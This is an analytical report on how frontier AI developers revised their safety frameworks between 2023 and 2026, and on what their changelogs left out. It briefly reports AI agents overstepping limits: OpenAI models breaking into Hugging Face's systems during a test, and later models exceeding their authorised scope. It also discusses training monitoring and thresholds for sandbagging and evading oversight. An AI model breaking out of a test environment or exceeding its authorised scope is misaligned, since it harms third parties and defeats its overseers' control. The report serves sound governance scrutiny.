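In version 3.3, released in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. The damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers smaller catastrophes but requires a more capable model.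 Anthropic said the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about, but did not say which of these changes has the larger effect.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and try to give a brief reason for it. But it guarantees fewer employees access to the unredacted report, replacing the earlier promise to share it with all staff with regular clearance with a minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which is understandable after a year of rapid hiring. However, the number of readers matters because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

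Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, because it was still at the top of the version list on Anthropic's website when the company added its August 2026 Risk Report there.

### Pausing without a duty to pause

Version 3.1 also added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases outside Appendix A. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0 and that it was only clarifying the point. The addition does not require Anthropic to pause, since it can strongly consider pausing and decide against it.

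Anthropic did then pause some of its work. It disclosed in a 31 August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error.

These pauses are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic dropped the duty to pause because it never intended to stop for anything. They also show that discretion can let a company pause over risks its rules don't cover. The old policy never made cyber operations a full capability threshold, only an item under investigation, and its pretraining clause was about securing model weights, so a company that paused only when its rules required it might well have carried on.

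However, Anthropic paused only particular activities, and only for a matter of weeks. Halting development of its next model while a competitor overtakes it would be much harder. The old commitment was meant for that situation, and the brief pauses do not show that Anthropic would stop in it.

Discretion also hides the decisions outsiders would most want to examine, because a company can announce a pause but usually leaves no visible sign when it considers pausing and decides to continue. Under the pretraining clause, an employee or auditor who knew that a model had reached the stated capability, and that the security standard was unmet, could identify a required pause that Anthropic had missed. The current policy makes this possible only in the first two scenarios of Appendix A, where they would also have to show what Anthropic knew about its competitors.

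## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI decided that a model called Astra had reached the framework's highest level of danger. Around that time the company paused some training, monitored its models more closely and promised to revise the framework. It does not appear to have published the revision by December 2026, so outsiders have had to judge these decisions against a version it wrote for weaker models.

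### The 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included self-copying and AI research. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

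For instance, a model was rated high if it could meaningfully help someone who had taken an introductory biology course create a weapon. OpenAI would then add safeguards and repeat the tests, and the protected model had to score medium or lower before release.

OpenAI also promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report every month to the company's leaders and board. Any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it.

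### High and Critical in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

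OpenAI explained in the changelog that it had dropped the low and medium risk levels because they played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected that the lower levels had helped people compare models. Under the earlier version's rules, medium was also the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. Version 2 instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement.

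OpenAI had a good reason to change how it assesses safeguards. It used to repeat the capability tests, a method it called flawed, and a model that refuses test questions may still answer them after a jailbreak. The company now compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. This method is more thorough, but its result no longer has to fall below a fixed level.

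The thresholds changed as well, in both directions.

| Danger | Critical in the beta | Critical in version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The first route now needs only "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the second is unchanged | Easier to reach |
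| Biological and chemical weapons | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, enabling anyone to create a known one, or completing the whole process without people | The route through helping "anyone" is gone | Harder to reach |
| AI research | Doing AI research fully autonomously, such as finding and validating a twofold gain in efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Probably harder to reach |
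| Escape and self-copying | Surviving and replicating with minimal instruction, or stealing its own weights | No threshold | Removed |

The new cyber wording is not among the changelog's twelve items, even though it made the framework stricter, so omissions from a changelog do not always favour the company.

### The five criteria

Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, the areas in which OpenAI sets thresholds and tests its models: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must meet five criteria to qualify:

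- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable by tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with that level of skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

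OpenAI put five other areas into Research Categories, where it promises to develop threat models and tests. The five areas are long-range autonomy, self-replication, nuclear and radiological threats, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI gave specific reasons for some of these choices, arguing, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

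The measurability criterion makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, since a threshold is little use if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. But the criterion also leaves some of the least understood dangers with the weakest obligations. Self-replication could trigger a halt to development under the beta, whereas the listed response in version 2 is to make it a Tracked Category.

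OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, the change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also said the risk did not fit the criteria, without saying which one it failed. The last criterion is the most likely, because manipulation often works gradually and people can sometimes undo its effects. It would be harder to argue that the risk was not severe enough, since the beta had described a critically persuasive model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

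### Who decides

In both versions, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision.

Version 2 makes the advisers somewhat less independent. OpenAI's leadership used to appoint the group in consultation with the board, but version 2 no longer mentions the consultation. It also drops the monthly reports and the rule that a proposed change to the framework must come with evidence for and against it. The group now reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but does not promise to publish the outcome, so if the text stays the same, readers can't tell whether the review took place.

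Version 2 also assigns no tasks to the Preparedness team. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI could not have followed the beta's procedures as written, but disbanding the team would not in itself breach version 2.

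### The clause on competitors

Version 2 added a clause that lets OpenAI change the safeguards it requires in an area where another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

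OpenAI disclosed the clause in the changelog and in a paragraph of *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2. Both describe a rival that *releases* a dangerous system, but the clause also covers a rival that only develops one. It is unclear how OpenAI could rigorously confirm what an unreleased model can do and how well its developer protects it.

An example illustrates the case for the clause. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone build a known biological weapon. Refusals by OpenAI's models now prevent much less harm, because a malicious user can go to the rival. They still obstruct legitimate biologists, some of whom may switch to the less protected model. Relaxing a few restrictions might then add little danger, and OpenAI's announcement would at least alert people to what had happened.

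But the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to the behaviour of a careless competitor rather than to the danger of its own model. If every developer had such a clause, one reckless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards. Malicious users could then choose from several weakly protected models, and fixing the first would no longer solve the problem. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective in order to avoid "a race to the bottom", but it only keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves.

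OpenAI also makes all the judgements itself, and it can publish its acknowledgement after making the change. But these conditions are quite specific, and it would be easy to notice if OpenAI announced an adjustment without sharing evidence about its rival's safeguards.

A less conspicuous passage is more worrying because a competitor's weak safeguards could count in favour of a release without OpenAI announcing any adjustment. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect their models. None of the clause's conditions applies to this routine assessment. The changelog mentions "the context of other systems available on the market", but readers could not tell from this that OpenAI had created a second way to take competitors into account.

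OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra in August and September 2026.

### What the changelog leaves out

Zhu found 42 material changes between the beta and version 2. Thirty weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, two strengthened one and ten were additions. OpenAI's changelog fully identified 18 of the 42, partly identified 14 and omitted 10. The share omitted or only partly identified, 57%, was the smallest among the developers whose changelogs and announcements Zhu traced. The exact figures depend on Zhu's coding, which was done with the help of language models and not repeated by a second person.

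One omission is footnote 6, which covers models derived from other models by distillation (training a smaller model on the original's outputs), fine-tuning (further training) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely). Under the footnote, if the original did not reach High, these models will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. The beta had no such exemption and committed OpenAI to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability.

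The exemption makes sense for most derivatives. Quantizing a model rarely makes it more capable, and a company that produces dozens of variants cannot study each one in depth. But fine-tuning a model on, say, computer security can make it much better at hacking. OpenAI would need a reason to suspect this before it studied the model in depth, and the most obvious way to find one is to run the kind of test the footnote lets it skip.

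The changelog only partly discloses a related change. In the beta, OpenAI said it would test model versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In Version 2, it suggests tailoring this testing to the access users will have, and says fine-tuning is appropriate if it plans to release the weights. The changelog mentions "more detail" on how OpenAI will draw out a model's abilities, but not that it might do less of this fine-tuned testing. It also doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped its rule to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

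OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside scrutiny. In the beta it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to the models it released, and said independent third parties would audit its test results. In version 2, outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside tests of safeguards. Zhu notes that none of the twelve items mentions the change to external access.

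The change did not end outside testing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, and the following month it pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company. But the beta contained language that would have supported a complaint that OpenAI had kept researchers out of a particular model, and version 2 contains little that would.

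### From the legal framework to the August pauses

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework uses a lower threshold for harm, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident. It also covers persuasion again, now called "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and has set no levels for it.

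That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework hardly covered testing. It requires a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but sets no such condition for running a test.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

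Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

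In the same post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, which is a stronger word than "evolve". OpenAI gave no date for the new version.

### The Astra designation

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Initially, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most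 powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

The evidence for the safeguards included two comparisons with Sol, both from OpenAI's own tests. In tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The beta had specifically required dependable evidence that critical models would not begin such dangerous tasks without explicit instructions. The simulation resembles that kind of evidence, but Version 2 has no equivalent requirement for Critical models.

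In this situation, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't define that standard, and the example safeguards in its appendix are for High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had already pointed out this gap. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but did not promise to.

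OpenAI stopped some work on Astra but continued some training and evaluation in August under the new controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had been holding back. The run was for future versions of Astra.

Version 2 doesn't settle whether this broke the rule. In August, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but is unclear on whether a forecast also triggers the halt. It also doesn't require OpenAI to include the Critical standard in the framework or show it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI could argue that the controls it introduced in August were that standard, and that work meeting them could continue.

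That reading is plausible, and the public record does not establish a breach. But under that reading, OpenAI can write the standard, decide that it has met it and resume work within a few weeks. A published standard for Critical models would have let outsiders check whether Astra's safeguards met a requirement that OpenAI set before it was under pressure to release the model.

### The autumn of 2026

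OpenAI slowed down again soon after the release. The Press Trust of India reported that it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after another security incident on 20 September. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Version 2 allows OpenAI to withhold a model for this kind of reason, but has no specific threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions.

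The company continued to release Critical models. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that it also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the three stages in which the company now handled a model: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access.

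This process fills much of the gap that the July incident exposed, but one passage is looser than version 2. OpenAI wrote in the post that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI may have been describing a wider range of decisions, including some at the research stage. If version 2 is still in force, the group must still review every covered deployment.

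### The text in force

Version 2 governed the Astra decision. The threshold in OpenAI's September post uses Version 2's wording on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which the beta did not contain, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 announcement. There is no sign that a third version had appeared by December. The November post describes new procedures that OpenAI was following, but it does not replace the framework.

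OpenAI's practice therefore became stricter than its text in most respects, with the halt rule as the main exception.

| Subject | Version 2 | What OpenAI reported doing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring during training | One possible safeguard | Required for reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as Sol |
| Isolation during training | General security controls for High models | Stronger isolation, with no live internet access for frontier training |
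| Moving between stages | Review of covered deployments | Safety review before each new stage |
| Development of a Critical model | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Paused some work and continued the rest under new controls |

When a company's models are breaking into other companies' systems, it is better for the company to act first and revise its framework later. But OpenAI's extra measures are not commitments in the framework, so the company can drop them without a revision. If it stopped monitoring in 2027 because monitoring was too expensive, an outsider comparing its conduct with version 2 would find no obvious violation. The outsider could see from the August and November posts that OpenAI's practice had changed, but OpenAI could say the posts only described what it was doing at the time.

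OpenAI's legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not solve this problem. It defines its highest level of cyber risk in the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical cyber threshold, but has no rule about halting development. It does commit OpenAI to publishing a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update to the legal framework. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule, has no such commitment.

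Anyone checking OpenAI's compliance therefore needs version 2, which sets out the company's obligations, and the dated posts, which show its conduct. The posts will also matter when a new framework appears. If version 3 required monitoring during training only for Critical models, OpenAI could accurately say in a changelog that it had strengthened version 2. But the new requirement would still be weaker than the company's practice in August 2026, which also covered models like Sol that were only High.

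## Revisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Between February 2025 and June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each loosened some of their commitments and tightened others. Google DeepMind described its main revision in general terms, Meta stated its most contentious change explicitly in a changelog, and xAI published no account of its revisions.

### Google DeepMind's "sharpened" thresholds

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025 and replaced it with version 3.0 that September. Both versions centre on Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for capability thresholds.

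| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Threshold for help with major cyberattacks | "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Oversight of the framework | The AGI Safety Council "will periodically review" its implementation | Review by "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
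| Safety cases after release | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Pausing | A response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | No counterpart |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance, and that the framework should address risks in proportion to their severity. That is a reason to reserve the thresholds for severe harm, but it does not explain why the company removed the number and dates from the research threshold.

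Version 2.0 gave the number only as an example of "substantially", and did not explain how to measure AI progress. Still, readers knew roughly how much acceleration counted. If the company had found that a model had doubled the pace of progress but denied that it had crossed the threshold, an outsider could have cited the company's own example. Under version 3.0, the two sides could disagree about whether a doubling is substantial, and nothing in the text would settle it.

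Losing the dates may matter more as time passes, because "historical" could also refer to recent years that AI tools may already have sped up. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady rate from 2020 to 2024, at 1.6 times that rate in 2025 and 2026, and at 2.4 times that rate in 2027. The 2027 rate would be more than double the 2020–2024 rate, but only 50% above the 2025–2026 rate.

Google DeepMind also deleted the words "can or" from the definition. A model used to reach the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development this much. Now it reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to do so, which, read literally, means the acceleration must already have happened. The company would probably act sooner, because it sets earlier alert thresholds and also assesses whether a model "will meet" a critical level. But under version 3.0 it can also base the alert threshold for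 AI research on its own experience of how much its models speed up its work, instead of on test scores. It reasons that no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. This is sensible, since a company's own records may be better evidence than an artificial test, but outsiders do not have those records.

The cyber threshold is harder to judge. Under Version 2.0, a model reached it by making major attacks at least ten times cheaper than they were with the AI tools of 2024. Under Version 3.0, a model reaches it by adding expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model adds more to a world with no AI tools than to one that already has them. But the company gives no figure for severe harm, and it dropped a separate threshold for models that make attacks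 on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper. An outside security firm could have tried to estimate whether costs had fallen tenfold, but to apply the new threshold it would first have to decide how much harm is severe.

### Unnamed reviewers and optional updates

Version 2.0 required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve Google DeepMind's response plan when a model came close enough to a threshold to trigger an alert, and it named three councils as examples. Zhu counts the removal of those names as a weakening, but the list began with "such as", and by Zhu's own rule such lists only illustrate. Google DeepMind could therefore have sent a plan to a body not on the list and still kept its commitment.

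Version 3.0 more clearly weakens accountability in two other ways. It does not require anyone to approve a response plan, and it no longer gives the AGI Safety Council the job of reviewing how the company implements the framework. In the spring of 2025, a journalist could have asked whether the council had carried out its review, but by the autumn the framework named no body responsible for one.

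Under version 2.0, the company also committed to updating a model's safety case after release, through changes to its threat models and through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Since version 3.0, it may update the safety case if monitoring after release shows a need. Someone who learned that a safety case had gone a year without an update could have called that a breach of version 2.0, but the company can now reply that no update was necessary. Version 3.0 did add a rule that a governance body must review any material update.

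The passage on pausing imposed little to begin with, because it described only what a response plan "may" involve. A model that reaches a critical level still needs an approved safety case before release, but version 3.0 requires only adequate security for further development.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Version 3.0 allows Google DeepMind to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. In a safety case for a model that people could misuse, the company may now consider whether another company's public model is equally dangerous and less well protected. If so, releasing Google DeepMind's model is less likely to add much risk. This is one of five factors, and it does not apply to safety cases for models that accelerate AI research. But Google DeepMind did not adopt the conditions that OpenAI attached to its clause on competitors, such as acknowledging the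 adjustment publicly and staying more protective than the other developer.

The earlier version also allowed the company to compare its model with others when setting security levels, but the test was stricter. The company could lower the recommended security if its model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under version 3.0, it can do so if comparable public models have weaker security. A competitor's weak security can therefore be a reason for the company to lower its own, even if nobody yet knows whether the competitor's model has done harm.

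In the introduction to version 2.0, however, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so its commitments were not unilateral. It deleted that sentence in version 3.0. The company thus replaced a vague excuse that covered the whole framework with more specific ones for releases and security. If the company publishes a safety case, an outsider can at least look for the specific comparison in it.

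### What version 3.0 strengthened

The safety review used to come before "general availability", meaning release to the public without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 requires it before any external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level. The review also covers large-scale internal use of models that reach a threshold for AI research. Flynn and colleagues explained that such models might act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into their own research.

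The company also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The company promised to update its framework at least once a year and to assess its own adherence each time. It had previously promised only a periodic review.

By Zhu's count, the revision weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened seven and added eight. The announcement fully identified eight of these 32 changes, but none of the 17 that weakened, removed or relocated commitments. Readers could learn from the word "sharpened", for example, that the definitions had changed, but they would naturally assume that the new ones were more precise.

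### Version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, strengthened the framework more than it weakened it. The company added two Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation, and can evade oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. The previous version described this second danger in a section labelled "illustrative only". The company now periodically assesses the risks of any model that reaches the second threshold, and must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

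The company also raised its recommended security for the misuse thresholds from level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had instead narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

Google DeepMind also made a small but valuable edit to its conditions for accepting a risk. Under version 3.0, it would accept the risk from a model that had reached a critical level "if, for example," certain conditions held, which left room for other conditions. Version 3.1 removed "for example". But one of the conditions is still that the model's security is at the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", so an outsider who found that a model's security fell short of level 2+ would not have shown that the company broke its framework.

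Some changes went the other way:

- The company now promises to review the framework every year, not to update it.
- It used to reassess a new version of a model that had meaningful new capabilities. It now does so only if it also believes that the increase could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.
- It can skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if a governance body finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

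All three changes are defensible. For instance, rewriting a sound policy just because a year has passed would be pointless. But the version's six-item changelog mentions none of them specifically, only "more detail on our risk management process". Zhu found that the changelog fully identified eight of the ten commitments the company had strengthened and none of the six it had weakened.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, judges v3.1 an improvement, mainly because of its lower thresholds and stricter security. The author also welcomes the company's apparent decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in writing a separate framework for legal compliance. The main criticisms concern accountability. Google DeepMind does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, when it will involve outside experts, who can block a release,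 or what happens if its internal teams disagree. The new governance section is one short paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" without naming anyone who holds them.

In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT, citing Quartz, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that Google was moving 90 specialists from DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. The specialists assess Google's models for risks that include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Several worried about their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team and co-wrote the 2025 announcement, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its access, computing resources and staff numbers. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would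 give them more influence.

The move may do no harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve safety cases have changed, because the framework names no team or council. For the same reason, Google did not have to revise the text. Version 3.1 appears to be current, since it was at the top of the list on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, at the end of July 2026.

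### Meta's two versions of version 1.1

By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number. The edit with the widest effect deleted "match or" from the statement of scope. Under the February file, the framework would have applied to a new Meta model exactly as capable as a competitor's best, but under the March file it would not. This is an odd exclusion, since a model that equals the most dangerous one available is just as dangerous. Meta may have had marginal risk in mind, since such a model would add little to the total, but it published no reason for the change.

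Meta made another edit, besides the one to the trigger for withholding a model, that probably widened its framework slightly. Meta counted an outcome only if it was "net new". It changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of that term, which turned a complete list of the ways an outcome could be new into a list of examples.

The replacement also complicates comparisons with version 2, because "version 1.1" could mean either the February or the March file. Zhu quotes the February wording as the earlier text. Someone who started from the March file instead would miss these edits.

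### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta handled its next revision much more openly. It published version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026, and wrote in the changelog: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" From that line alone, a reader can tell which commitment changed and in which direction, but not why.

Under version 1.1, if evaluations showed that a model posed a high risk, Meta would "not release the frontier AI externally". Version 2 allows deployment, but only if Meta has defined, implemented and validated enough safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If tests without safeguards suggest that the model has crossed the high threshold, Meta also needs "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks.

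The change is smaller than the two labels suggest. Under Version 1.1, Meta was also to work on safeguards until the risk was moderate, presumably so that it could then release the model. Version 2 sets out what must happen before that release, and it is more demanding in one respect, because safeguards that work only against ordinary users would not be enough. It also specifies that the need for extra evidence depends on how the model performs without safeguards, so Meta cannot avoid the requirement by testing only the protected version. Zhu recorded changes in both directions and classed the commitment as weakened under the rule for mixed cases.

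The old rule was much simpler for an outsider to apply, though. If a leaked evaluation had rated a model as high risk and Meta had released the model publicly, that would have been enough to call for an explanation. Now those two facts are consistent with the framework, so the outsider would also need to see the evidence about the safeguards and judge whether it was "strong" and the safeguards "sufficiently robust". Meta could restore much of outsiders' ability to check its compliance by publishing that evidence with each release.

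The rest of the revision mostly added material. Zhu traced 49 commitments in the old framework and found 57 new ones in version 2, along with 13 that Meta had strengthened and 11 that it had weakened, removed or relocated. Meta's seven-item changelog fully identified 27 of these 81 changes. Of the 54 it did not fully identify, 42 were new commitments. Meta had little apparent reason to hide those, so the changelog was probably too short to describe every change. Short changelogs may also explain why other developers left out some weakenings.

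### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and revised it ten days later. It then issued new versions on 20 August 2025, 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026. Zhu compared the files and counted these changes:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
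| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The totals are 43 changes towards looser commitments, 23 towards stricter ones and 22 additions. xAI therefore improved a fair amount of its framework but did not publicise the improvements. This makes it harder to see that the December 2025 revision mostly strengthened the framework, unlike the revisions before and after it.

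In its August 2025 revision, xAI replaced a commitment to have outside red-teamers test its safeguards. Zhu classes the new wording as weaker because of who does the testing. Under the February text, an outsider could have asked xAI which external testers it had used and treated "none" as a broken commitment. The August text gives much less support for that complaint. One of its sentences on disclosure uses the words "may also provide", so xAI can provide nothing without breaking it.

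Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file. The new file omitted "AISI", an abbreviation used by government AI safety institutes, from the list of organisations xAI had worked with to identify the topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu does not count this change as material because it altered no commitment. It did alter a factual claim about outside involvement, and xAI did not indicate whether it was correcting an error.

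xAI's June 2026 revision removed the framework's clearest numerical test. In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures whether models lie. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The new version instead sets "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each risk xAI identifies, with a margin of security, and requires xAI to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable.

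The new criterion covers more, because a model can be honest on a benchmark and still help someone build a weapon. EU law also uses the term "systemic risk", so xAI may have rewritten the passage with regulators in mind, though it has not said so. But anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could have tested whether the model met the old criterion, while checking the new one requires xAI's own assessment of each risk and its decision about how large the margin should be.

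### What the numbers were worth

The removed numbers varied in usefulness. xAI's was easy to check but undemanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Keeping it as the sole criterion would have given false reassurance. Google DeepMind's tenfold reduction in the cost of cyberattacks was a more serious standard, but applying it would have required good estimates of what attacks cost with and without the model. The company's other number, a twofold acceleration, was only an example, and there was no agreed way to measure it.

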